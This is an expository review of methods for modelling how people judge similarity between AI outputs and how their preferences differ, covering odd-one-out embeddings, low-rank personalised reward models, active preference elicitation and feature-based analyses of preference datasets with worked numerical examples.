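A map's axes are arbitrary, so it may show that two outputs are alike without showing how. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a different model. Participants looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. The pictures came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts, which allows about 1.06 billion sets of three. According to *How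 the mind sees the world*, an account of the study, around 5,000 people provided 1.46 million answers, covering 0.14% of the possible sets.

The model gives each object a list of scores, x, none of which can be negative. It measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding up the results, written x_A·x_B. The probability that people see A and B as the most similar pair is then

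exp(x_A·x_B) / (exp(x_A·x_B) + exp(x_A·x_C) + exp(x_B·x_C))

For example, suppose three outputs about rice have these invented scores:

| Output | Brevity | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| A: a short "no" | 1 | 1.5 |
| B: a long answer advising against it | 0 | 1.5 |
| C: a short "yes" | 1 | 0 |

The similarities are 2.25 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the short "yes" as the odd one out 72% of the time, the long answer 21% and the short "no" 8%.

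To find the scores, the program minimises the usual loss plus a penalty:

−Σ log P(recorded answer) + λ × (sum of all scores)

The penalty pushes most scores to zero, and λ controls its strength. Rotating the axes would usually make some scores negative or turn zeros into positive values, so the method favours one set of axes. Researchers can then name a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

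This produced 49 dimensions, which *Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior* (Hebart, 2025) describes as largely sufficient to account for people's similarity judgements. The properties involved include being natural, valuable or able to move, according to *From fluffy to valuable*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, which describes the method, reports that individual dimensions were highly reproducible. The exact number of dimensions is less meaningful, because a stronger penalty would leave fewer.

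### Similarity between AI outputs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns images or single concepts. A chatbot's output takes longer to read and can contain false claims, so the results may not apply to it.

Some studies use language models as judges of similarity. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models 35,000 triplet questions each about 128 object concepts, such as "lion" and "banjo". They compared the resulting maps with one based on 4.7 million human odd-one-out answers from a later THINGS dataset. Models trained to follow instructions matched the human map more closely than models without that training. This is evidence about how models organise concepts, but it doesn't show which outputs people see as alike.

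Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, studied that question more directly, using ratings instead of triplets. Eight people rated 90 pairs of model responses from 1 to 5, with three people rating each pair. They first rated overall similarity. A day later, they separately rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form, such as layout and sentence structure. They were told to ignore which response was better.

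Overall similarity correlated more strongly with similarity in meaning (0.71, controlling for form) than with similarity in form (0.33, controlling for meaning). Whether both responses used lists was the best single predictor of similarity in form. The raters agreed with each other much more about form than about meaning, so a map based on several people's answers might represent formatting more reliably than content.

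The study also shows why a developer can't simply replace these judgements with a language model's text embedding. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of meaning and only 0.14 with their ratings of form. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61.

One pair of responses explained what a linear graph is in mathematics. The embedding model gave them a similarity of 0.85 out of 1, but people rated their overall similarity at only 2 out of 5. One response was long and defined the term correctly, while the other was short and gave a definition that contradicted its own example. In an earlier dataset, 25 people rated the quality of both responses and gave the flawed one a higher average score, 3.9 against 3.2. We can't tell whether they missed the mistake or forgave it because the response was shorter.

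A possible compromise is to use human judgements to adjust an existing embedding. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* does this for pictures by learning a transformation that makes a vision model's odd-one-out choices agree better with people's. For text, a similar transformation could place outputs that nobody has judged, which ordinal embedding can't do by itself.

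### From similarity to preference

We can predict preferences from a similarity map, as Info-Synth does, by giving each rater a position on the map and assuming that they tend to prefer nearer outputs. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed this ideal-point model, in which the position represents the rater's ideal output. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI outputs. With a logistic choice rule, the formula is the same as for a triplet judgement, with the ideal as the reference. A vote for A over B therefore counts as a judgement that A is more like the rater's ideal than B is, even if nobody has written that ideal.

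Unlike a weighted sum of features, this model can represent a rater who likes more of a feature only up to a point. Suppose a rater's ideal length is 60 words and one unit of distance is 50 words. If two outputs differ only in length, the rater will choose 18 words over 120 about 68% of the time, and 70 words over 18 about 66% of the time. A single weight for length can't reproduce these preferences, because it always places 70 words between 18 and 120 in the ranking.

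A shared map could also reduce the number of votes needed from each rater. On a five-dimensional map of 100 outputs, all raters share the outputs' 500 coordinates, so each rater's own votes are needed only to estimate the five coordinates of that rater's ideal. This works only if the differences that make outputs look dissimilar are also the ones that matter for preference.

Suppose two long answers about rice are identical except that one says to chill rice within two hours and the other says within two days, which is dangerous. On a map with one axis for style and one for safety, let the two long answers be 0.5 units apart, and let a short, safe answer be 2 units from the safe long one. If a rater's ideal is the safe long answer, the model predicts that they will choose the dangerous answer over the short, safe one 98% of the time.

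*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) addresses this kind of problem by learning both the ideal and the distance measure from preferences. If squared differences in safety count 25 times as much, the predicted chance of choosing the dangerous answer falls to about 10%. But there is more to learn, because in five dimensions a general distance measure of this kind has 15 adjustable numbers in addition to the five coordinates of the ideal.

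Reweighting helps only if the map has a safety dimension. An analyst who keeps only the dimensions needed to predict similarity judgements may drop one that rarely affects those judgements but sometimes decides which output people want. To find that dimension, the analyst would have to ask people directly which output they prefer in pairs of outputs that look almost identical.

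## Recovering the dimensions on which raters differ

A similarity map shows which differences between outputs people notice, but raters may notice a difference and all feel the same way about it. To find the differences that divide them, we can analyse the votes of many raters together. If people who prefer the short answer about leftover rice also tend to prefer short answers about tax and gardening, one number per person might predict many of their choices. Low-rank preference models look for a few such numbers. ("Low-rank" is the mathematical term for a large table that a few numbers per row and column can reproduce.)

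### A few shared scoring directions

The model is the Bradley–Terry model with a personal utility for each rater:

P(rater u prefers A to B) = σ(Δᵀ V w_u)

Δ is the embedding of output A minus the embedding of output B, a list of d numbers. V, called a reward basis, is a table with d rows and K columns. Each column is a scoring direction, which turns an embedding into a single score. w_u is a list of rater u's K weights, one for each score. All raters share V, so in this model they differ only in how much they care about each score.

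For example, suppose an embedding has just three numbers, and we use two scoring directions with these invented values:

| | Plainness | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Each 100 words | 0 | 1.2 |
| Each hedge | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| A direct opening | 0.8 | 0 |

The short answer about rice is about 100 words shorter than the long one, has three fewer hedges and opens directly, so Δ = (−1, −3, 1). It therefore scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 points higher on plainness and 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 points lower on detail.

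Suppose one rater, Ann, has weights (1, 0.4) and another, Ben, has weights (0.3, 1.4). Ann's utility gap is 1 × 2 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.4, so she picks the short answer 80% of the time. Ben's is 0.3 × 2 − 1.4 × 1.5 = −1.5, so he picks it 18% of the time. The short answer would win 49% of their combined votes, so a pooled model would treat the pair as a near-tie, although neither rater is close to indifferent.

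Sharing directions across raters greatly reduces how many numbers we have to learn. Real embeddings often contain 4,096 numbers, and at that size separate models for 200 raters would need 819,200 weights. With eight shared directions, we need 32,768 numbers in V plus 1,600 personal weights, eight per rater.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same linear model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* and analysed how much data it needs. They derived an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training votes and its error on the whole population. Collecting more votes from the same raters lowers this limit only up to a point, because those raters may not be typical of the population. For a fixed number of votes, the limit is lowest when each vote comes from a newly drawn rater. But one vote per person would reveal almost nothing about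 how individuals differ, so a project that needs personal weights has to balance the number of raters against the number of votes from each. They also show that a pooled model is often better when raters agree, since it has less to learn.

Another option is to predict a rater's weights from known characteristics, such as age or education. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) does this with a table of weights that links every characteristic to every number in the embedding. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 numbers, a full table has 81,920 entries, but a table of rank three needs only (20 + 4,096) × 3 = 12,348 numbers. This method can make predictions for someone who hasn't voted yet. However, it gives the same weights to any two people with the same recorded characteristics, and it was tested on simulations and reward models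 instead of people.

### Learning the directions from votes

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained reward model's internal representation of each output as the embedding. It leaves that model unchanged and adjusts V and every rater's weights together to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The calculation averages over each rater's votes first, so raters who voted more often don't count for more.

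LoRe requires each rater's weights on the directions to be zero or positive and to add up to one. If one direction rewards length, the model therefore needs another that rewards brevity to represent raters who prefer shorter outputs.

In each test, half of the raters helped train the shared directions. The other half were new, and LoRe learned their weights from an average of about four votes each on PRISM, nine on PersonalLLM and 50 on the Reddit data. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over both halves.

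| Dataset | Raters | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 2,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, least varied tastes | 2,000 simulated | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training votes per rater | 40 people | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training votes per rater | 40 people | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, as published | 1,286 people | 62.5% | 71.0% |

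The PersonalLLM results mainly show that LoRe works when its assumptions hold. Each simulated rater's utility was a weighted sum of scores from ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes.

The Reddit result comes from real people, but the advantage fell from 5.6 points to 2.8 when training votes per rater rose from 100 to 150. Part of the original advantage may therefore have come from the pooled model having too little data.

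The PRISM result is unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored preferred outputs as plain text and rejected ones as lists. The rejected outputs therefore reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks that identified them as rejected. After they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. LoRe's developers told them that the fault had affected the published accuracies. PRISM is the only dataset the two papers share, so the correction applies most directly to that row.

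### Starting from a table of votes

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of model but train it differently. Because V and the personal weights multiply each other, the likelihood can have many separate peaks, and training that starts from random values may end up at a poor one. To avoid this, they use the table of votes to find a good starting point.

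Suppose three raters judge the same three pairs, and we write 1 for a vote for the first output and −1 for a vote for the second:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

We can reproduce all nine votes by assigning the numbers 1, 1 and −1 to the three raters and to the three pairs, then multiplying each rater's number by each pair's number. Real votes are less regular, so one number for each rater and each pair won't be enough. If we allow each of them, say, six numbers, singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the numbers that come closest to reproducing the table.

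Shenfeld and colleagues then train a neural network to predict the pairs' numbers from the text, so that it can also score new outputs. Finally, they adjust the network and the raters' weights together to increase the predicted probability of the raters' actual votes, with a penalty on large weights. When they left out the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs.

The method needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM doesn't provide because participants wrote their own prompts. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o simulate PRISM participants based on their survey answers, and collected about 50 simulated votes per prompt. They also made a smaller dataset with 84 simulated raters, each assigned a taste for two qualities, such as concision and formality. On both datasets, personal weights predicted the simulated raters' choices better than a pooled model did,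 even with fewer than ten answers from each new rater.

They also ran a study with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs so that the program could learn their weights, then compared GPT-4o's default answer with a version revised to suit them in 15 more pairs. The revised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

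This is good evidence that the whole procedure produces answers people like, but it doesn't show that the personal weights were responsible. The program chose each revised answer from a large pool, while the default answer wasn't selected this way. If most volunteers liked more engaging answers, for example, making every answer more engaging might have worked just as well. A better control would have shown each volunteer some answers revised for another volunteer.

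### Placing a new rater

Once V is fixed, a new rater adds only K unknown numbers. Ordinary logistic regression can estimate them, using the scores on the shared directions as features, so the result no longer depends on the starting point.

Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question to reduce the uncertainty in these weights, using a rule closely related to D-optimal design. They calculate which combination of scores is most uncertain, then try to generate two outputs that differ along that combination. This method estimated a new rater's weights in 10 to 20 questions. In tests with simulated PRISM raters, 15 selected questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Training a separate reward model for one simulated rater took more than 500 questions.

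AMPLe (Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning) skips the first stage because the analyst chooses the scoring directions in advance. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) used existing reward models to score answers for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. As in LoRe, a rater's weights on these attributes can't be negative and must add up to one.

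AMPLe begins by treating all possible weights as equally likely. It picks the pair for which the possible weights are split most evenly between the two answers. After the rater chooses, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by 1 − γ if those weights favour the chosen output and by γ if they don't. If γ = 0.2, one mistaken answer makes the true weights four times less likely relative to weights that favour the chosen output, but a later correct answer can reverse this.

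The researchers avoid the usual logistic update because it can converge to the wrong weights when they must add up to one. If a rater is more consistent than the program predicts, the program can't increase all the weights, so it may instead shift weight toward an attribute on which the compared outputs differ a lot.

The table shows how often AMPLe's estimated weights led to the wrong prediction for a simulated rater, both when AMPLe selected the questions and when they were chosen at random. The update was the same in both cases. The simulated raters gave wrong answers about 10% of the time in the assistant task and 20% in the summary task.

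| Questions answered | Assistant, selected | Assistant, random | Summaries, selected | Summaries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 21.8% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8.3% |

With four attributes, AMPLe needed about 20 questions when the simulated rater made no mistakes and about 40 when the rater got roughly one answer in ten wrong.

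People might need more comparisons. AMPLe's rule depends on which output each set of weights scores higher, but not on how much higher. It can therefore rank a pair of almost identical outputs highly, as the volume-removal rule in robotics can. The researchers removed only pairs whose outputs had exactly equal scores.

AMPLe and OPEN both rely on a fixed list of features, so neither can learn about a taste that isn't on its list. Learned directions can avoid this problem, but they are much harder to interpret.

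### Why the directions have no fixed meaning

In the rice example, we could replace plainness and detail with their sum and their difference. The short answer's advantage is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on the first and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 on the second. If we change Ann's weights from (1, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3), her utility gap is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.4, the same as before. Ben's new weights are (0.85, −0.55), and his gap is still −1.5. Every other prediction also stays the same.

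This works for any table R that has an inverse, because

(V R)(R⁻¹ w_u) = V w_u

People usually call this rotation, although R can also stretch the directions or tilt them toward each other. We can't determine which version is right from votes, however many we collect. If an analyst says that a model's third direction represents formality, we should ask what prevented the program from mixing it with the others.

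LoRe's rule against negative weights can reduce the ambiguity. It excludes some versions, such as the one that gives Ben −0.55, but it may allow others. An analyst can also choose axes by a further criterion. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues found the axes along which their outputs' scores varied the most, then asked GPT-4 to label each one from the outputs at either end. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resembled the tastes they had assigned to the simulated raters. These axes don't depend on rotation, but they depend on how much R stretches each direction.

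The safest option is to interpret only quantities that don't depend on R. One is V w_u, which combines the directions with a rater's weights to give that rater's overall scoring rule.

### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues build on this in Reward Basis Decomposition, which splits each rater's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is rater u's departure from it. V w̄ is then a scoring rule for the whole population, and V δ_u is the personal adjustment. The method allows negative weights, so two raters can pull in opposite directions along the same column of V. It also penalises large adjustments, which encourages the program to put whatever raters have in common into w̄.

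Averaging Ann's and Ben's weights gives w̄ = (0.65, 0.9), with departures of (0.35, −0.5) for Ann and (−0.35, 0.5) for Ben. For the original pair, the shared part of the utility gap is −0.05 and the personal parts are +1.45 and −1.45, so almost all of each rater's preference is personal. Suppose we replace the short answer with a long one that opens with "no" and doesn't hedge. Its advantage over the hedged answer is 2 on plainness and −0.3 on detail. The shared part is then 1.03 and the personal parts are +0.85 and −0.85, so both raters tend to prefer the new answer, Ann strongly and Ben only slightly.

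With this split, we can easily test whether personal weights are useful by setting every δ_u to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicts held-out votes.

The Community Alignment dataset contains comparisons from raters in five countries. The researchers used 200 English-language raters, with a median of 225 pairs each. The full model was about 67% accurate, 3 points better than the pretrained reward model. Removing every personal adjustment changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which is within the noise. Weakening or removing the penalty on personal adjustments didn't help, and neither did restricting the analysis to raters with at least 200 pairs.

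Learning personal weights for 60 new raters didn't help either. The shared scoring rule predicted 66.6% of their votes. Adding personal weights learned from five answers lowered this to 65.4%, and adding weights learned from 50 answers lowered it to 66.1%. On PRISM, a scoring rule fitted to a rater predicted their votes no better than one fitted to another rater chosen at random.

A method that can't detect personal preferences would produce the same results, so the researchers also tested it on data with known differences. Among 60 simulated raters who often disagreed about the same pairs, a rater's own scoring rule was 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. The researchers also altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of raters had opposite preferences along one direction. With only 15 pairs per rater, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would probably have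 found a strong, simple division among PRISM's raters, but it could have missed weaker differences, since even in the simulations it matched only about half of the raters to their own preferences.

### Interpreting the shared rule

To find out what the shared rule rewards, the researchers had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as confidence or formatting. They averaged the differences between the paired answers' embeddings to get a direction for that quality. They then measured how closely the shared rule aligned with that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

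Seven of the 11 qualities aligned with the rule more closely than random directions typically did. After the researchers removed the part of the rule that matched the pretrained reward model, five still did: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. These labels are tentative because all of the alignments were below 0.08 and a quality's direction can depend on which language model wrote the example answers. When a different model wrote them, the direction for repetition partly reversed, with an alignment of −0.25 between the two versions.

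Even for the shared rule, quite different lists of numbers can give similar scores. When the researchers fitted the rule separately to two halves of 941 raters, the two lists had an alignment of only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The outputs probably vary so little along many embedding directions that votes barely constrain the rule there. An analyst can therefore trust the rule's scores for outputs similar to those in the data, but not its individual numbers.

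### Do the directions reflect people or outputs?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that adding more than about six directions brought little further improvement. Accuracy could level off there even if people differ in many more important ways, because each new rater supplied only 40 answers, and extra weights are harder to estimate from so few. The votes also came from GPT-4o playing different people, so the result may not reflect how real people differ.

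The number of raters also limits how many dimensions can be recovered. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that three raters can't show more than three dimensions of disagreement, however complex the wider population's preferences are.

The outputs also limit which dimensions can be recovered. If every answer to a question about grief is secular, raters can't reveal whether they would have preferred a religious one. In the model, Δ then has no component along the secular-religious direction, so a rater's weight on that direction doesn't affect any vote.

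Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens in practice. They studied two dimensions on which people's values differ around the world: traditional against secular-rational, and survival (an emphasis on security) against self-expression. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to represent different positions on these dimensions. The participants' choices varied widely, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. On average, only 15% of a model's four-answer sets contained at least one traditional answer.

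The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about seven on each dimension. If everyone had chosen at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

The researchers then tested whether training could pick up these values from PRISM's outputs. They replaced the human ratings with verdicts from a GPT-4o judge that always chose the output closer to a given value, such as tradition. None of the four training methods they tried learned the preference well. Next, they asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". Models trained on these answers with the three methods that change parameters beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with close to half the time when trained on PRISM's outputs.

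So PRISM's outputs are too alike to reveal some preferences people may well have. This could explain why personal weights didn't help on PRISM. It explains less well why Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit on Community Alignment either, since Zhang and colleagues built that dataset with deliberately varied answers. Personal tuning also brought only a small gain in PRISM-X.

The embedding remains a possible cause. Eldagla and colleagues used a reward model trained to give each output a single score for everyone, so the embedding may have discarded information about what divides people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' outputs are, provides some indirect support. It reports, using 25 human ratings for each example, that reward models and other automated judges matched people's ratings less well where raters disagreed. Fitting the same personal weights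 to several other embeddings would test this directly. Community Alignment would suit this test well because it includes 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the same answers.

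## Decomposing preferences into named features

Named features make findings about preferences more useful. A developer who learns that raters dislike hedging can check the claim, disagree with it or change the training data in response. There is little the developer can do after learning only that raters reward a certain direction in an embedding of 4,096 numbers. An analyst can choose the named features in advance or have a program discover them.

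### Features chosen in advance

The analyst lists features, scores every output on each one, and fits the linear utility model by logistic regression. Each weight is the change in the log-odds of an output being preferred when that feature increases by one unit and the other listed features stay the same.

The condition that other features stay the same matters a great deal. Suppose raters dislike length, with a weight of −0.4 for every 100 words, but like bulleted lists, with a weight of +1. Long outputs often contain lists, as the long answer about leftover rice might if it listed its caveats as bullet points. We collect 1,000 comparisons in which one output is 100 words longer than the other:

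| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Longer output wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer output has a list | 800 | 65% |
| Both or neither have a list | 200 | 40% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 60% |

A regression on length alone gives a weight of +0.39, so we would conclude that raters like long answers. If we add lists as a second feature, the regression recovers weights of −0.4 for length and +1 for lists, because the 200 pairs with matching formatting isolate the effect of length. With only 20 such pairs, the estimates would be much less certain.

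LMArena's rankings have the same problem, since a model may win votes through formatting. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, added four style features to its Bradley–Terry regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The model became

log-odds that the left output wins = β_left − β_right + Σ γ_k z_k

where the βs are the strengths of the two AI models, z_k is the difference between the outputs in style feature k, and γ_k is that feature's weight. A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also included emoji and emotional tone. It found a weight of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings, so one unit on its length scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.27. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

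Choosing which features to control for is partly a matter of interpretation, as Arena acknowledges. If a longer output wins because it contains a caveat the user needed, the regression may attribute some of that benefit to length and underrate the model that wrote the caveat. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) supports controlling for length in practice. It made a similar correction to an automated benchmark, after which the scores agreed better with Chatbot Arena's rankings and developers could gain less by making their models wordier.

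A program can count headings, but qualities such as factuality require judgment. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used a language model to score each output on 13 qualities, including readability, factuality and repetitiveness, and added length as a fourteenth feature. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and fitted a logistic regression. When GPT-3.5 scored outputs for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the weights included 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for having enough detail and 0.187 for factuality.

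A model with 14 weights can't fit much noise. When the researchers trained two of these models on separate halves of the data, their scores agreed much more closely than those of two standard reward models, even on outputs selected for high scores. With Flan-T5, an older language model, as the scorer, the method's choice from 16 outputs beat a random one in 74% of comparisons judged by Claude 2, compared with 59% for a standard reward model built on Flan-T5.

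The weights are harder to interpret than the feature names suggest. A high weight on helpfulness explains little, because "helpful" is almost a synonym for "preferred". With Flan-T5's scores, the largest weight was +0.42 for "fail-to-consider-context", which sounds like a fault. But in GPT-3.5's scores, a sensible answer about what Java can do got 2.1 on this feature, and the one-word answer "Robots" got −0.2. High scores therefore seem to mean that the output did consider the context, so anyone relying on the name would get the preference backwards.

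### Discovering features from pairs of outputs

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that doesn't need a list of features. It first converts each of the two outputs into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one embedding from the other, giving x = e_A − e_B. The researchers left out the prompt because including it didn't consistently improve predictions.

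The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes x with a few features from a list of 32:

z = keep-strongest(E·x)

x̂ = D·z

E is a table of weights that turns x into 32 feature values. The "keep-strongest" step sets most of these to zero, leaving about four per pair on average. D then turns the remaining values back into 1,536 numbers. Training adjusts E and D to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. A positive value in z means output A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

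Limiting each pair to four active features makes the features easier to name. In low-rank models, the shared scoring directions can be mixed together without changing any prediction. Here, mixing two features would usually increase the number of active features needed to reconstruct a pair equally well, so training favours some sets of axes over others. For the long and short answers about rice, the feature values might be +1.2 for "lists exceptions", +0.9 for "gives advice for vulnerable people", −1.8 for "answers directly", −0.6 for "explains the cause" and zero for the other 28.

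So far the features are only numbered. To name one, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for that feature and describes what distinguishes the outputs. It does this five times with different pairs. GPT-5 mini then tests each description on 300 other pairs by deciding which output, if either, fits it better. The fidelity of a description is the correlation between these decisions and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.

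With 32 features and 300 pairs, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for only 3% of the feature's variation. Movva and colleagues report high fidelity for most features but still advise analysts to treat a description as a starting point and read examples across the feature's range.

The last step finally uses the votes. For each feature j, the researchers fit

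log-odds that A is preferred = α + β_j z_j + γ × (difference in word count)

This analysis holds length constant but not the other 31 features, so two features that often occur together can both appear to explain the same preference. To check for this, the researchers put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 remained significant.

They report each effect as a change in win rate, which is output A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature minus its predicted win rate when B has more, for the same difference in length. A change of −31 percentage points therefore means that the output with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time.

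### Measurable and expressed preferences

Because only the last step uses votes, the method separates a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways in which the paired outputs differ, and so the preferences that raters can show. Expressed preferences are the features that predict raters' choices.

PRISM and Community Alignment show why this is useful. Participants in both datasets were asked to start conversations about values, but PRISM's paired outputs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the subject at all. Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or suggest concrete steps. This is probably because Community Alignment's answers, unlike PRISM's, were generated with a prompt asking for diverse values. A developer could check which features vary before paying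 anyone to vote.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Several of the features they found bear on whether people would prefer the hedged answer about rice:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
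| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point |

The short answer would probably do well in the first two datasets. The preference seems to be reversed in PRISM, but its participants were often discussing subjects like abortion and religion, where people value a neutral answer differently than they do on food safety. "Prefers definite answers" is therefore a poor description of people in general, even if it fits the votes in one dataset.

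Preferences about refusals conflict more seriously. Refusing the user's request lowered an output's win rate by 31 points on LMArena, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Developers often mix preference datasets for training, and these two would give a model contradictory training signals.

The researchers tried to correct this by reversing the votes on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained after the reversal was right on 46.2%, with no loss in overall performance. This is good evidence that the method found the votes responsible for the problem. But the new labels record what the researchers thought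 voters should have chosen, so they no longer measure what voters prefer.

### How much the named features capture

Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that response A won than to one that response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The named features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a black-box reward model, so they captured about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. They also captured 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, so most of the gap to the reward model comes from the embeddings rather than from reducing them to a few features.

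The researchers also compared the features with the reasons raters wrote for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The 33.3% means that the model accepted loose matches or that many explanations were vague, but the difference is large, so the features seem to describe something that raters also notice.

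Named features can also show how raters differ. In Community Alignment, the weight on paragraphs over bulleted lists varied far more between raters than any other weight. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each rater a personal weight for this feature improved AUC on new votes by up to 1.1 points after 16 conversations. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on the same dataset, but they estimated several unnamed weights at once. Personalising only the most divisive feature may make a small effect easier to detect. It also lets a developer personalise formatting without personalising political content.

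An analyst may have to choose between predicting a preference well and being able to describe it. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared several ways of extracting 32 features from 27,734 pairs and tested how well the features predicted AI judges' choices. The sparse autoencoder produced 18 features with descriptions that passed a fidelity test, while principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, produced four. Both methods had an AUC of just over 0.6 for GPT-5.1's choices. Features taken from a neural network trained on the judge's choices raised the AUC to 0.81, but no more than six of them had usable descriptions.

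Wedgwood and colleagues also used the 18 features to compare AI judges with people. Outputs that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, rather than flexibility or uncertainty, did better with all three AI judges and worse with people. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could train a model toward this style even though no one asked for it.

### Asking a language model for the features

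A language model can also read pairs directly and suggest why one output won. In constitutional AI, a written list of principles guides a model's judgements. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from judgements to such a list.

A language model first reads one comparison at a time, including which output was preferred, and proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every comparison, and either chooses an output or marks the principle as not relevant. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones. The top few form the constitution.

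To check a constitution, the researchers gave it to a language model and measured how often the model's choices matched people's. On 65 held-out comparisons from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, because its default choices already matched most of the raters' choices. A more informative test reversed every label, so GPT-4o's default choices were usually wrong. GPT-4o then matched 66% of the labels with a constitution and 27% without one, which shows that the principles carry information about the choices. Findeis and colleagues caution that the list of principles is incomplete and that a second run could produce different principles that fit equally well.

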